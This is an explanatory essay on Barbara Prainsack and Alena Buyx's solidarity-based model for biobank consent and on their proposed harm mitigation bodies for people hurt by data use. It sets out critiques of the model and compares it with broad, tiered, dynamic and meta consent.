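# Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx's solidarity-based approach to governing biobanks and health data

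## What did Prainsack and Buyx propose for research biobanks, and why?

Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx proposed a solidarity-based approach to how biobanks, which store human samples and health data, should treat the people who supply them. A person who joins a publicly funded biobank would agree once, at enrolment, to research that nobody has planned yet. The biobank would then spend less on asking for new permission and more on helping anyone who comes to harm. Prainsack and Buyx first published the idea in *Solidarity* (2011), a report for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. They returned to it in *A solidarity-based approach to the governance of research biobanks* (2013), an article in *Medical Law Review*.

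Prainsack, a political scientist, held a six-month fellowship at the Council in 2011; she is now a professor in Vienna and chairs the group that advises the European Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies, according to the University of Vienna's page *Univ. Prof. Dr. Barbara Prainsack*. Buyx was the Council's assistant director in 2011. She is now professor of ethics in medicine and health technologies at the Technical University of Munich and chaired the German Ethics Council from 2020 to 2024, according to the Munich page for the article *A Framework Aged Well*.

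### Why biobanks strain the usual rules of consent

A research biobank is an organised collection of biological samples and linked health data. According to *Fair Shares and Sharing Fairly*, a survey of public views on biobanking, researchers can draw on the same samples for years, and many biobanks keep adding to participants' records as their health and circumstances change. Pathology departments have long kept tumour tissue without much public argument. Prainsack and Buyx trace the newer controversy to a project in Iceland that sought to combine the health records, family trees and DNA of the whole population, and to the size of the collections that followed, some with material from hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers can search such a collection for patterns without starting from a hypothesis.

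Consent is awkward for biobanks because they often can't name the research question, or even the disease, when someone enrols. In a drug trial, by contrast, a doctor can tell a volunteer what the drug is, what it might do to her and what the trial hopes to find out.

Suppose a woman gives blood and access to her medical records to a biobank collecting material for heart disease research. Five years later, another team wants to search her DNA for variants linked to dementia, and then a drug company asks for the same data.

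Specific consent requires separate permission for each study after that study has been explained, so the biobank has to contact her twice more. If she has moved or ignores the letter, the new studies go ahead without her data. Under broad consent, she gives permission once, at the start, for future studies within stated limits, and an ethics committee checks whether the dementia study and the company's study are acceptable. Under tiered consent, she gives permission by category. She might have agreed to heart research and brain research but refused all commercial use.

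Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, explain why specific consent suits biobanks badly. New projects may use the stored samples dozens or even hundreds of times a year. Each round of requests costs money, and the people who don't answer may differ from those who do, which skews the results. Volunteers who receive too many requests may drop out or start agreeing out of routine, and then their consent means little. Tiered consent avoids most of these requests, but research seldom divides neatly into public and private. If a university runs the dementia study with a company's money, it isn't obvious which of the woman's boxes applies.

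A more radical option is blanket or open consent, in which participants agree to any research. Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to something unknown. Defenders of open consent in genomics answered with the idea of veracity, the duty to tell participants what is known and to admit what cannot yet be known. Prainsack and Buyx adopted that idea and built their own form of agreement around it.

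### What the authors mean by solidarity

People use the word "solidarity" for everything from trade union loyalty to a vague warm feeling, and some philosophers have dismissed it as too loose to be useful. Prainsack and Buyx wanted a usable definition. In 2011, they defined solidarity as shared practices that reflect "a collective commitment to carry 'costs'" in order to assist others. By 2016, they had revised the wording several times and added the similarity between helper and helped to the definition. *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity* (Prainsack and Buyx, 2016) defines solidarity as an enacted commitment to carry the costs of assisting people in whom one recognises a similarity that matters in the situation.

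Prainsack and Buyx give the example of two strangers sitting together on a delayed flight who will both miss their connections. If one feels sorry for the other but does nothing, she is showing empathy. She shows solidarity if she lends the other her phone to rearrange the journey, because she gives something up to help someone she recognises as being in the same predicament. The neighbour may also have diabetes, but that has no bearing on this act.

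The costs can be trivial (a seat on the bus) or serious (an organ), and they need not be financial. The helper may also benefit. A person who registers as a bone marrow donor and feels good about it has still acted in solidarity, although under the later version of the definition an act doesn't count if self-interest is the main motive. The similarity is subjective. It depends on what the person sees in the situation, and someone else in the same position might have noticed only the differences. Solidarity is also not good by definition. Prainsack and Buyx give the example of a person who identifies with a belligerent separatist group and enlists in its army, which fits the definition.

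Charity, like solidarity, involves accepting a cost to help someone, but in charity the better-off give to the worse-off, who have no claim to the gift. People in a relationship of solidarity are equals in the respect that matters, however unequal they are otherwise. For example, I might help someone who is ill because I could fall ill too. Prainsack and Buyx add that solidarity often develops into rights, as with public health care, while nobody can legally enforce charity.

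Prainsack and Buyx describe three tiers through which solidarity can become more formal. The first is help between individuals. The second is help that has become normal conduct in a group, such as a self-help group for people with the same disease. The third consists of contracts and laws, such as those of a welfare state. Higher tiers develop from lower ones, though a law can remain in force after the sentiment that produced it has faded, and many good informal practices never need to become law.

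In a biobank, the first tier of solidarity is a participant's decision to accept some risk and inconvenience to help others. The second is the biobank's practice of treating participants as partners to whom it owes respect, openness and honesty. The third would be a binding duty on researchers to share data, and eventually a change in consent law to recognise this kind of partnership.

Prainsack and Buyx say that a biobank participant recognises a similarity mainly with her fellow participants, and to a lesser extent with the future patients who may benefit. This is easy to believe for a biobank devoted to one illness, since many volunteers will have the illness or love someone who does. For a general collection such as UK Biobank, Prainsack and Buyx rely on the fact that everyone needs medical treatment from time to time, which is a pretty weak bond. The bond with fellow participants is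 also limited, because it consists in taking part in the same biobank and so can't fully explain why anyone joined. The proposal needs people to be willing to help and could survive some doubt about their reasons, but the word "solidarity" means less in a general biobank than in a patients' group.

### The rules of the model

The participation agreement comes first and has two parts. In the first part, the biobank states its mission, funding, governance and goals, and describes its current research. It also sets out current and possible future commercial arrangements, because studies of donors had found that people care a good deal about companies making money from their bodies and data. The biobank lists the foreseeable risks and benefits, states explicitly that the list may be incomplete, and warns that the samples may be used for research no one can yet envisage, with ethics approval wherever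 the law requires it.

For her part, the participant signs a consent form confirming that she has thought about the advantages and disadvantages, including the worst cases for herself and her family. If a leak could cause someone to lose a job or an insurance policy, the biobank may ask her to complete a personal risk assessment before signing, as the Personal Genome Project at Harvard did with its volunteers. The form may include legal waivers. She can ask a named representative of the biobank questions before she signs and at any time afterwards.

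The woman in the example would sign once, and the dementia team could then use her DNA without writing to her. By signing, she would also let the biobank link her record to data about her in other archives, subject to the usual confidentiality rules. Researchers in many countries could already do this without asking, but Prainsack and Buyx include it in the form for the sake of honesty. If a later study needs new information from her, the biobank may contact her, preferably by email, and she is free to ignore the request.

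Prainsack and Buyx propose that a biobank contact participants only about findings likely to matter significantly for their own health, which is a stricter rule than some volunteers might like. Much genetic research compares large groups, such as people with and without Parkinson's disease, and finds variants that are somewhat more common in one group. Such a finding may mean very little for a single carrier. Curious participants can look up what the biobank publishes online, and Prainsack and Buyx count that effort among the costs participants have agreed to bear. Some commercial firms argue that people have a right to their individual results. Prainsack and Buyx sympathise with the dislike of paternalism behind that claim, but they think participants in a publicly funded biobank can reasonably waive this right in order to keep expenses down.

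In return, the biobank must put research on pressing health needs ahead of research that promises the highest profit. A governance board or trusted intermediary has to enforce that order, with real power to decide rather than advise. The drug company could still take part, but its project would have to wait behind more urgent work, and a biobank run chiefly for profit could not claim solidarity as its basis. Prainsack and Buyx also want every research biobank to make data sharing an obligation.

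The model applies only to new participants. People who gave samples under older terms keep those terms, as Prainsack and Buyx repeated in a short summary for the Progress Educational Trust. They also made the promise about purpose stricter in that summary, writing that research goals may change but the public benefits the biobank names at the outset should hold for its whole lifespan.

Half of the participation agreement is a consent form, even though *Solidarity could provide policy solutions*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' press release for the report, announced that such agreements should replace "traditional consenting procedures". In the same release, Prainsack described the permission as covering future research that falls within the biobank's broad aims and has been approved by an ethics committee, which is more or less broad consent. The report itself is somewhat looser, because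 it allows research goals to change and ties ethics approval to legal requirements. By 2016 Prainsack and Buyx were recommending broad consent by name, together with oversight by independent boards, and that is probably the fairest reading of the proposal as a whole.

### The argument for spending less on prevention

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning in the 2011 report goes roughly like this:

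1. People who join a biobank are willing to accept some cost, including some risk of harm, in order to help others.
2. In most biobank research the risks to participants are small.
3. Going back to participants again and again is expensive and holds up research.
4. A public biobank should therefore ask for open-ended agreement at the start, and move resources from preventing small risks to mitigating the harm that actually occurs.

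The first premise starts with a factual claim. Biobanks typically don't pay their volunteers, so a person who signs up is presumably willing to give something for nothing. Prainsack and Buyx add that future public biobanks should expect this willingness from the outset and build their rules on it. Joining shows that a person accepts some cost, but not how much. They recognize this, and say that the costs must be "very limited" for the model to be acceptable, with research to establish what level of risk most people will tolerate. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise.

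To support that premise, Prainsack and Buyx argued that the main dangers were that someone would identify a participant without permission and that an insurer or employer would then discriminate against her. They knew of extremely few cases in which taking part in a biobank had led to discrimination. The common genetic variants that researchers mostly studied at the time predicted little about any one person, which insurers seemed to recognise, and the United States and other countries had begun to pass laws against discrimination. This was a fair summary for 2011, though Prainsack and Buyx acknowledged that it might become outdated. They noted that full DNA sequencing could reveal rare variants with much larger effects, and that a participant whom the law protects at home may have no such protection abroad.

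Mikkelsen and colleagues worry more about the risks. They agree that the physical risk is minimal once the blood is in the freezer, but argue that the risk from leaks, hacks and careless sharing is correspondingly larger, because biobanks have a reason to gather as much data as they can and keep it for decades. They add that the likelihood of a leak depends mostly on how well the biobank is run, and hardly at all on whether a given study concerns the heart or the brain. A letter to the woman about the dementia study would therefore tell her almost nothing about her actual risk. This point strongly supports Prainsack and Buyx, and it seems a better argument against specific consent than the claim that the risks are small, since it still works if they turn out to be large.

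The evidence for the third premise is patchier. Prainsack and Buyx cite researchers who complained of heavy administrative costs, but their chapter on biobanks doesn't estimate the cost of a round of re-consent. Their most striking case is TwinsUK, a long-running study of twins at King's College London, which had to go back to 6,000 volunteers about a new use of their DNA sequence data. The department's director told them that only one per cent did not give consent. Prainsack and Buyx use the case to suggest that most participants find such risks acceptable, and it does support that. The exercise may have been a lot of work for little new information, but without it about 60 people's data would have gone into research they had not agreed to, and the case doesn't settle what a biobank owes them.

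The conclusion calls for a move away from risk-based consent, which treats consent as a way to prevent harm and every new study as a new risk that requires a new warning and signature. *Banking (on) the Brain* (2014), an article on brain donation in the United Kingdom, describes some of the history behind this approach. After an outcry over hospitals keeping organs from post-mortem examinations without consent, lawmakers wrote rules that centred on individual autonomy and protection from risk, and the Human Tissue Act 2004 replaced a test that had considered only whether anyone objected. The article adds that a signed form also protects doctors and researchers from lawsuits. Prainsack and Buyx similarly complain that consent began as a protection against harm but has become a stamp of approval that people treat as if it were autonomy itself.

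Prainsack and Buyx keep autonomy as the guiding principle at enrolment. They argue that an autonomous person can decide to accept a degree of risk and uncertainty, as everyone does in almost every other part of life, and that the detailed disclosure exists so that she can decide properly. They also maintain that their idea of solidarity is compatible with a liberal view of society, in which the state has to persuade people of solidarity and can't simply demand it. But they reject the idea that because she must decide whether to join, she must also decide again every time. In the abstract of the 2013 article, they criticise "overly restrictive and burdensome, exclusively autonomy-based governance", which is stronger wording than they used in the report. The abstract otherwise keeps the same two elements, people's willingness to take part in a public biobank and a stronger emphasis on harm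 mitigation.

Prainsack and Buyx suggest two uses for the money now spent on repeated consent. They first say it would do more good in disease research, but a few pages later they want it to pay for harm mitigation, including a fund to compensate participants who suffer discrimination or other harm. The money could cover both if the savings are large and harms are rare, as they expected. If harms turned out to be common, research and compensation would compete for the same money, even though participants under this model give up their say over each new study on the understanding that the biobank will help them if something goes wrong.

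## How would people harmed by the use of data be helped?

In 2011 Prainsack and Buyx proposed that each biobank help its own participants who were harmed. A committee in the biobank would meet when someone reported harm, and it could make binding decisions, including whether to compensate her and in what form. The money would come from a share of the biobank's research or infrastructure funding, and the funder would underwrite it. The committee would act on the biobank's behalf, so a participant with a grievance against the biobank would have to bring it to the biobank's own committee.

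By 2016 Prainsack and Buyx wanted the fund to be run by people independent of the organisations using the data. It could help someone even if nobody had broken the law, and it would accept claims from people harmed by the use of other people's data. The money could come from taxation or from a small part of a project's or institution's budget. In a short account for the Progress Educational Trust, Prainsack described the money as an earmarked share of what an organisation or project spends on using data. A fund could serve an institution, a region or a country. The people running it would also tell data users, and sometimes regulators, how to prevent the same harm from happening again.

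Aisling McMahon, a legal scholar at Maynooth University in Ireland, then joined Prainsack and Buyx to design a national version, the harm mitigation body (HMB). *Big Data Governance Needs More Collective Responsibility* (McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack, 2019) proposed one HMB for each country, possibly as an independent arm of the data protection authority. A steering committee of legal experts, data protection experts and lay members would govern it. Any individual could apply, but companies could not, at least at first. Every data controller in the country (a person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are used) would have to join and pay a percentage of its profits, or of its funding if it makes no profit. The article is inconsistent about funding, because in a later passage taxes pay for the national bodies. The levy on controllers fits the rest of the design better, since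 the article also discusses raising the amount each controller pays.

### Why the fund outgrew the biobank

The 2011 argument relied on the risks being small. Five years later, Prainsack and Buyx held that almost any data set could identify people if linked to enough others, and that any data could be sensitive. A postcode or a list of the shops someone visits could be used to label them a bad mortgage risk or an expensive patient.

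A person can also be harmed by the use of other people's data. McMahon and colleagues mention a cardholder whose credit limit fell because other people who used the same shops had poor repayment records. A fund that helps only a biobank's own participants would not help him.

All this weakens but doesn't refute the premise that the risks are small. It may be possible to identify people from a data set even if this rarely happens or rarely leads to harm. McMahon and colleagues acknowledge that relatively little is known about how common or severe these harms are, which is one reason they want a body to record them. The risk to an ordinary biobank participant may still be low. But low risk was a condition of the original proposal. Progress Educational Trust's *What do research biobanks, social media and the NHS have in common?*, which summarises the proposal, explicitly limits the shift towards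 harm mitigation to cases where risks are generally low.

Prainsack and Buyx argued that nobody can fully assess the risks of a data set in advance, because the harm depends on what people later do with it. Some people will suffer harm however careful everyone is, and they shouldn't have to cope alone. This is a good argument for a fund to help them, but a much weaker one for open-ended consent, because someone who accepts a small risk to help others hasn't accepted an unknown one. It also doesn't support spending less on prevention. The fund was first proposed as a partial substitute for prevention, but the later articles present it more as an addition. In 2016 the first step was to reduce the risk of re-identification wherever reasonably possible, and under the HMB scheme regulators and data controllers must still keep risks down.

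The role of solidarity also changed. Unlike a biobank volunteer, the cardholder with the reduced limit never agreed to bear a burden for others. McMahon and colleagues therefore argue largely that it is unfair for companies to take most of the commercial benefit from data while individuals bear the harm, often with no legal remedy. They think HMBs would be worth having even in a country that adopted no other part of solidarity-based governance.

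### Taking a case to a harm mitigation body

McMahon and colleagues open with two invented cases, one inspired by a book by Mary Ebeling. After years of trying to conceive, Paula miscarries five months into a pregnancy. For months afterwards, shops send her advertisements congratulating her on her baby's "milestones". Her partner phones the companies, tells them to delete the couple's names and asks where they got Paula's details, but gets no answer. Paula suspects one of her doctors passed them on but can't prove it.

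To petition an HMB, Paula would send a simple letter or form explaining what happened and why she thinks data use caused it, with any evidence she has, such as a medical report. There would be no fixed time limit, but she would need a good reason for a long delay. An investigative panel would first check whether her case could pass three tests. If so, the panel would ask her for more information, and perhaps consult data experts, before deciding. McMahon and colleagues don't apply the tests to Paula's case, but it is a good one to try them on.

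The first test is whether the harm is significant. Harm is significant if a reasonable person in Paula's position would think so, or if a data controller could reasonably foresee that she would. Psychological harm counts, and Paula's case should pass easily. The case of Mustafa, the other invented person, might not. He pays more than twice as much as a friend for a plane ticket and concludes that the airline raised the price because he had been browsing expensive coffee machines. Prainsack and Buyx accept that his harm could seem very minor.

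The harm must also be undue. It may not be if a fair legal requirement justifies it, as when the police lawfully include someone in a criminal investigation on grounds that contain no hidden bias against poor people. No law required anyone to send Paula advertisements for baby products, so she meets this condition too.

Finally, there has to be a plausible connection between the harm and the use of data. A court would normally ask whether the data use probably caused the harm, but an HMB would ask only whether a reasonable person would find it plausible that it could have. Suppose the evidence pointed to a 30% chance that some use of data had cost a man his job. A court would reject his claim, while an HMB might accept it, although Prainsack and Buyx put no number on "plausible". Paula barely needs the lower standard, since the shops could hardly have congratulated her without some data about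 her pregnancy. Her difficulty is that she can't show who supplied the data, which an HMB wouldn't require.

If Paula succeeded, the HMB could apologise on behalf of the controllers, tell them and policymakers what had gone wrong, pay her some money, or do all of these. If it turned her down, she could appeal to a board within the HMB. People who only want to put a harm on record, as Mustafa might, could fill in a short feedback form instead. The HMB would publish an annual report on the claims it had investigated and report any patterns to regulators. If dozens of women complained about the same retailers, for instance, it could investigate the practice. The HMB might also learn from a run of rejected petitions that the public needed an explanation of why a fear was groundless, or that a panel was judging too strictly.

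### How this differs from suing under the GDPR

People in the European Union can already claim compensation under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It covers financial and other damage, but only if the damage results from an infringement of the Regulation. A controller escapes liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Putting this part of the burden of proof on the controller should help claimants, but McMahon and colleagues argue that when copies of the same data sit in many places, each controller may find it easier to show that the fault lay elsewhere.

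They assume that somebody broke the law in Paula's case and that she can't prove the link. Her position may be somewhat better than that, because the GDPR gives people a right to find out where a company got their data and, in some circumstances, to have the data deleted. A retailer that ignored a valid request from Paula would itself be breaking the law, and she could sue over it. The HMB would then pause her petition until the case was over, and would be unlikely to pay her as well if she won.

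An HMB would make more difference where nobody has broken a law, or where the law doesn't cover the data at all. Fully anonymous data, for example, fall outside the GDPR, even if their use hurts people. In another case, a man in Massachusetts lost his driving licence after facial recognition software matched his photograph to another driver's. He got it back 11 days later at a hearing where he had to prove his identity, but a court rejected his claim for damages. An HMB could at least have considered paying him. An HMB would be stricter than Article 82 in one respect, though, because it would require the damage to be significant or undue, which Article 82 does not.

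### How much people would receive

McMahon and colleagues describe the payments as financial support that wouldn't necessarily cover a person's whole loss. If it was unclear at first whether the system was affordable, an HMB could pay a set percentage of each loss, such as 60%.

In an invented example with illustrative figures, someone re-identifies a woman who gave blood for heart research. An employer learns of her condition and withdraws a job offer, and she loses €10,000 in income. If the harm mitigation body (HMB) covered 60% of her loss, she would receive €6,000 and bear the rest herself. This might still leave her better off than going to court, because she would have no legal costs. Compared with the compensation for participants discussed in the 2011 report, the HMB would be open to far more people but might give each of them less.

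Paula's payment can't be set as a percentage of financial loss, because she has lost no money. The panel would have to choose a figure for a harm like hers, and Prainsack and Buyx say only that worse harm should bring a larger payment.

### Who would bear the cost, and does any such body exist?

No-fault payments could become expensive, because an HMB would accept weaker evidence than a court and would also hear claims about lawful data use. McMahon and colleagues answer that an HMB could pay only part of each loss, and that the levy could rise if people started to prefer HMBs to the courts. They compare the procedure to that of Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers and generally deals with claims within three months. The comparison is helpful for cases where nobody can find the culprit, but it is little help in estimating cost, because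 the Bureau pays only when the other driver was at fault.

The authors also suggest that individual institutions might one day run their own HMBs on a set share of their budgets, starting at perhaps 1%. For an institution with a budget of €5 million, that would be €50,000 a year, enough for eight payments of €6,000 before any running costs. This might be plenty if harms are as rare as Prainsack and Buyx believed in 2011. If a hundred participants lost their jobs because of one leak, it would be far too little, and the funder's guarantee in the original plan would matter a great deal.

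National bodies would also have a funding problem, because people would apply in the country where they live, while companies would pay the levy where they are established. If a company in the United States harms people in Finland, the Finnish HMB pays them, but the company's levy goes to the American HMB. McMahon and colleagues assume that claims and contributions will roughly balance in each country, and they propose an international mechanism to even out the costs if they don't. That assumption looks optimistic for small countries whose residents mostly use foreign services.

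No harm mitigation fund or HMB appears to be operating anywhere as of December 2026, so none of this can be checked against experience. Prainsack and Buyx knew of none in 2016, and in 2019 McMahon and colleagues wrote that the idea needed more work before anyone could consider putting it into practice. Digital Transformations for Health Lab's *Putting data solidarity into practice* (2025), a guide for governments and businesses, gives HMBs their own chapter but still presents them as a novel mechanism. Prainsack helped launch the guide that October, according to the University of Vienna's *New publication* (2025). Her *Data solidarity*, a set of slides on the website of Poland's data protection authority, also includes the HMB in a "proposed" structure. Some of the language has reached public bodies. A brochure on the training site of Belgium's Health Data Agency mentions "supporting anyone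 affected by misuse", which is a narrower aim because an HMB would also help people harmed by lawful use.

### Discretion, deterrence and personal choice

The panels would have a lot of discretion. In 2016 Prainsack and Buyx promised a firm set of questions and indicators, including categories of eligible harm, to guide decisions. McMahon and colleagues declined to write detailed rules in advance because people are still discovering what harm data can do. They would have the steering committee publish its criteria and make the procedure transparent, and they expect fuller guidelines after several years of cases. This is reasonable for a new institution, but early applicants would have little idea of their chances, and two people with similar losses could get different decisions.

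A levy that everyone pays is a weak deterrent, because a hospital that protects its records pays at the same rate as one that doesn't. When the HMB pays Paula, the retailers pay nothing extra. McMahon and colleagues reply that HMBs are meant to support people, while data protection authorities would still police controllers. Those authorities can already impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but McMahon and colleagues aren't sure that this is enough. In *Data Solidarity*, Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues (2022) called for fines heavy enough to deter even powerful companies from data uses that carry high risks and bring the public little benefit.

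One remedy would be to charge careless controllers a higher levy, much as insurers charge more to drivers who keep crashing. This could work where many people complain about one company, but not for harms that nobody can trace to a particular controller, which are a large part of the reason for having HMBs.

The test of undue harm also has an exception. McMahon and colleagues say that harm might not be undue if a person signed up to a web service fully aware that it fell short of good data practice but broke no law. An HMB could then turn her away because she chose the risk. This exception is awkward because it relies on individual choice, which McMahon and colleagues doubt protects people very well. They warn that asking for consent can give people a false sense of control over their data, and Prainsack and colleagues add that nobody can reasonably expect individuals to read and digest the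 terms of service of many online tools.

Much would depend on what the panels counted as full knowledge. If Paula's details had come from a pregnancy app whose terms lawfully allowed it to share them, a strict panel might say that she had agreed. The exception would seldom apply if panels required proof that people had understood the terms, but it would shut out a great many people if clicking "I agree" were enough.

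It could even cause trouble for biobank participants, who confirm when they sign the participation agreement that they have considered the worst cases. If that counted against them, people who had knowingly taken a risk to help others would be left without help. Prainsack and Buyx presumably don't intend this, since their example is a service with poor standards, not a well-run biobank. But they give no general rule for telling the two situations apart, and leave the panels to decide case by case.

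## Does solidarity justify asking for less consent?

In 2009, the legal scholars Timothy Caulfield and Jane Kaye were among those who objected that nobody can give informed consent to unknown research, an objection Prainsack and Buyx acknowledge. However much the woman in the biobank example wants to help, she can find out very little about studies that nobody has planned.

Prainsack and Buyx reply that an autonomous person may knowingly accept uncertainty. Taking a job or having a child can be an autonomous choice even though people can't foresee how it will turn out. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, add that some ethicists consider it paternalistic to stop people from giving broad consent if they find it acceptable.

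This is a good argument for letting a biobank offer broad consent, but not for letting it offer only broad consent. Someone who would accept any amount of uncertainty about university research, but none about commercial research, is also exercising her autonomy, yet under the participation agreement she must accept both or stay out.

Wiertz and Boldt, both medical ethicists at Freiburg, agree that a letter about each new study would tell participants almost nothing about their risk, but argue that self-determination includes deciding which purposes to support. The woman might object to the drug company's study even if she were certain that her data would never leak. People may also forget over the years that they joined, and then their failure to withdraw is weak evidence that they still agree. Wiertz and Boldt suggest regularly publishing information about current research and letting people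 withdraw. Prainsack and Buyx's biobank would already publish findings and answer questions, so it could probably do this cheaply.

Caulfield and Kaye also argue that only the public, not researchers or ethics boards, can decide which research is in the public interest. Wiertz and Boldt find this convincing, but they think it calls for public involvement in choosing and revising the consent model and doesn't rule out broad consent. The argument is awkward for Prainsack and Buyx, who give a governance board or trusted intermediary the job of putting health needs ahead of profit. Giving participants seats on that board would partly answer it.

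### Two views of the person

Prainsack and Buyx concluded in 2011 that whether solidarity conflicts with autonomy depends on how one thinks of a person. On the liberal view, the individual comes first, with her own interests and rights. She may decide to act in solidarity, but nobody can demand it of her. On the relational view, people's identities and preferences grow out of their ties to family, friends and community. Solidarity then comes before individual interests and rights, and neither the community's interest nor the individual's automatically overrules the other.

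Prainsack and Buyx intend their definition of solidarity to fit both liberal and relational views of the person. This is convenient for policy, because a biobank can write its consent form without deciding which view is right, but it also limits what can be proved from the definition. If the liberal view is right, the biobank has to persuade a participant who dislikes commercial research, and can't use solidarity as a reason to ignore her. If the relational view is right, the biobank may weigh her wishes against the needs of patients, but her wishes still count, and broad consent isn't automatically justified.

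In his *Book review* (2017) of Prainsack and Buyx's *Solidarity in Biomedicine and Beyond*, Edward Dove quotes a footnote in which they call individual practices that involve choice a "vital precondition" for laws based on solidarity. Dove asks whether they would consider a law illegitimate if it had not grown out of such practices. They would face a similar difficulty with a rule that took choice away from biobank participants, because they hold that people's choices help make such rules possible.

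### Three kinds of solidarity, four studies

Wiertz (2023) argues in *How to Design Consent for Health Data Research?* that people in this debate mean three different things by solidarity, and that Prainsack and Buyx's meaning supports a limited form of tiered consent better than the broad consent they recommend.

She imagines a patient with a rare disease who enters a clinic and learns that she also has cancer. The clinic is running study A on cancer and study B on her rare disease. Within five years it will start study C on cancer and study D on the rare disease. All four use only data. Under specific consent, the clinic asks her about A and B now and about C and D when they begin. Under broad consent, she agrees to all four or to none. Under tiered consent, she can agree to A and B alone, to everything, to the cancer studies (A and C) or to the rare disease studies (B and D).

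Solidarity can simply be a motive. People sometimes help others because they recognise something in common with them, which doesn't imply that they should. White men who prefer to hire other white men, for example, are acting in solidarity in this sense. This motive matters for consent because it gives patients interests beyond protecting themselves. Wiertz cites Hansson and colleagues, who argued in 2006 that a ban on broad consent deprives well-informed people of a way to support research as widely as they wish. But some patients want to help one group in particular, and tiered consent suits them better. How much weight to give these options depends on what people want. Wiertz says the options would have a different value if 99% of a population favoured broad consent than if only half found it acceptable.

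Solidarity can also be understood as a practice that is often valuable but that nobody has a duty to join, and Wiertz attributes this view to Prainsack and Buyx. Since they accept that solidarity can do harm, they need a way to tell good forms from bad ones, and they suggest that solidarity based on widely shared traits is often preferable. Wiertz finds this unconvincing. Women and men are groups of similar size, yet solidarity among women may counter an injustice while solidarity among men may prolong one. Nor does the small number of trans women seem to make solidarity among them less justifiable.

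If practices of solidarity are generally valuable, Wiertz continues, a clinic should make room for as many as it can. The patient may feel solidarity with everyone who falls ill, with other people who have cancer, or with people whose rare diseases researchers have neglected. Broad consent lets her express only the first, and Wiertz criticises Prainsack and Buyx for overlooking the others. Wiertz would still restrict the choices. In her view, a consent form should not offer the option of excluding AIDS research, given the prejudice against people with HIV, or let white people exclude studies of the health of people of colour.

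This argument is less secure than it looks, because data don't run out. Using the patient's record in all four studies takes nothing away from A and C, so she helps other people with cancer as much as if she had ticked only the cancer box. Tiered consent lets her keep her record out of B and D, but refusing to help people with a rare disease is not obviously an act of solidarity with people who have cancer. Prainsack and Buyx could add that she is free to join a biobank devoted to cancer.

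Wiertz has a better case regarding people who would otherwise give no data. Suppose that 80 of a clinic's 100 patients would sign a broad consent form, 12 would give data only for cancer research, and 8 would refuse everything (these figures are invented). Under broad consent, each study gets 80 records. Under tiered consent, the cancer studies could get 92 and the rare disease studies would still get 80. But if 20 of the patients willing to give broad consent chose only cancer research because the form offered that option, the rare disease studies would get only 60. Whether tiers help research would depend on how many patients join because of them and how many share less.

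The limits on choice are also a problem, because a patient who ticks only the cancer box keeps her data out of AIDS research just as effectively as one who ticks a box refusing it. Wiertz's restriction is worthwhile because it would stop the clinic from inviting people to act on a prejudice, but it couldn't guarantee that every group of patients benefits equally.

### When solidarity becomes a duty

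Some philosophers reserve the word "solidarity" for action against injustice and treat it as a duty. Wiertz draws on Carol Gould, who describes solidarity as aiming to overcome domination and exploitation. Such a duty falls on everyone alike, so there is little reason to let people choose among causes. It could support broad consent, or even research without consent. But the duty might cover only A and C, if cancer research addressed an injustice and research on the rare disease did not.

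Wiertz reads a 2001 article by Chadwick and Berg, and the 2014 article on brain donation, as using solidarity to deny that consent is needed at all. The brain donation article's subtitle includes "From Consent to Authorisation", which suggests that its proposal may keep some form of permission. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* claims instead that solidarity is what justifies researchers in exposing competent people to risk.

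Wiertz gives several reasons why a duty of solidarity might not justify research without consent. The duty might be too weak to override other concerns. People might be able to fulfil it in another way, such as by donating a significant amount of money, and taking part in research may be riskier for some than for others. She also denies that the general benefits of medical research are enough to create such a duty. In her view, there has to be an injustice to correct, and society would at least have to distribute the results fairly. Gould herself concludes that solidarity should lead people to reject commercial use of health databases, which would rule out the drug company's study whatever the participant had signed.

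Prainsack and Buyx can't rely on this version, because they hold that nobody has a moral duty to act in solidarity. Their concept can give people a reason to agree to broad consent, but, as Wiertz points out, it gives a biobank no reason to disregard someone who would rather decide study by study. They therefore need another argument for offering broad consent as the only option, and the obvious one is cost.

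### What would it cost to offer choices?

Tiered consent mostly avoids the work of repeated requests, because the patient makes her choices at enrolment. But staff have to explain a longer form and perhaps translate it into several languages. The biobank also has to record each person's choices so that a team in another country, years later, can tell what she allowed. Wiertz and Boldt conclude that tiered consent takes more work than broad consent but less than specific consent. Some studies already ask people whether private companies may use their samples, so offering at least one such choice is feasible.

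Choosing the categories may be harder than paying for them. Mikkelsen and colleagues object that tiered consent is unjust because any set of categories reflects particular values. Wiertz and Boldt answer that a form can also offer specific consent to anyone who dislikes the categories, but they admit that this brings back the laborious procedure. They also suggest that the public could help choose the categories, which wouldn't satisfy everyone but might satisfy most.

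A biobank could start with a single checkbox for commercial use. Prainsack and Buyx already want it to disclose its dealings with companies, and a checkbox would let people act on that information without withdrawing from the biobank. Nobody in this exchange estimates what tiered consent would cost, but one or two checkboxes would probably cost too little to rebut Wiertz's argument.

Digital tools go further and let people change their choices. Dynamic consent uses an online platform where researchers and participants can keep in touch. If the platform were used for specific consent, the patient would receive a message when study C began, read about it in a format that suited her, and answer from home. The platform could also give her a short multiple-choice test to check her understanding. But people who receive many requests may still agree out of habit.

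Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose meta consent to avoid this, letting people choose how they want to be asked. The patient could give broad consent to cancer research in public hospitals but require a separate request whenever a company was involved. The platform would apply her settings to each new study, and she could change them at any time. If she picked broad consent for everything, she would be doing so because she preferred it to the alternatives, which fits Prainsack and Buyx's appeal to autonomy better than their own form does.

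According to Wiertz and Boldt, even supporters of dynamic consent expect the platform to be expensive to set up, though they think it would be fairly cheap to run, especially as a national system. Researchers disagree about how much meta consent would add to the cost of broad consent. People without the equipment or skills to use a website might drop out of research, unless hospitals or doctors' surgeries helped them fill in the form. The argument from cost would be much weaker in a country that already has a good online health service, but it would still be reasonable for a single biobank that had to build everything itself.

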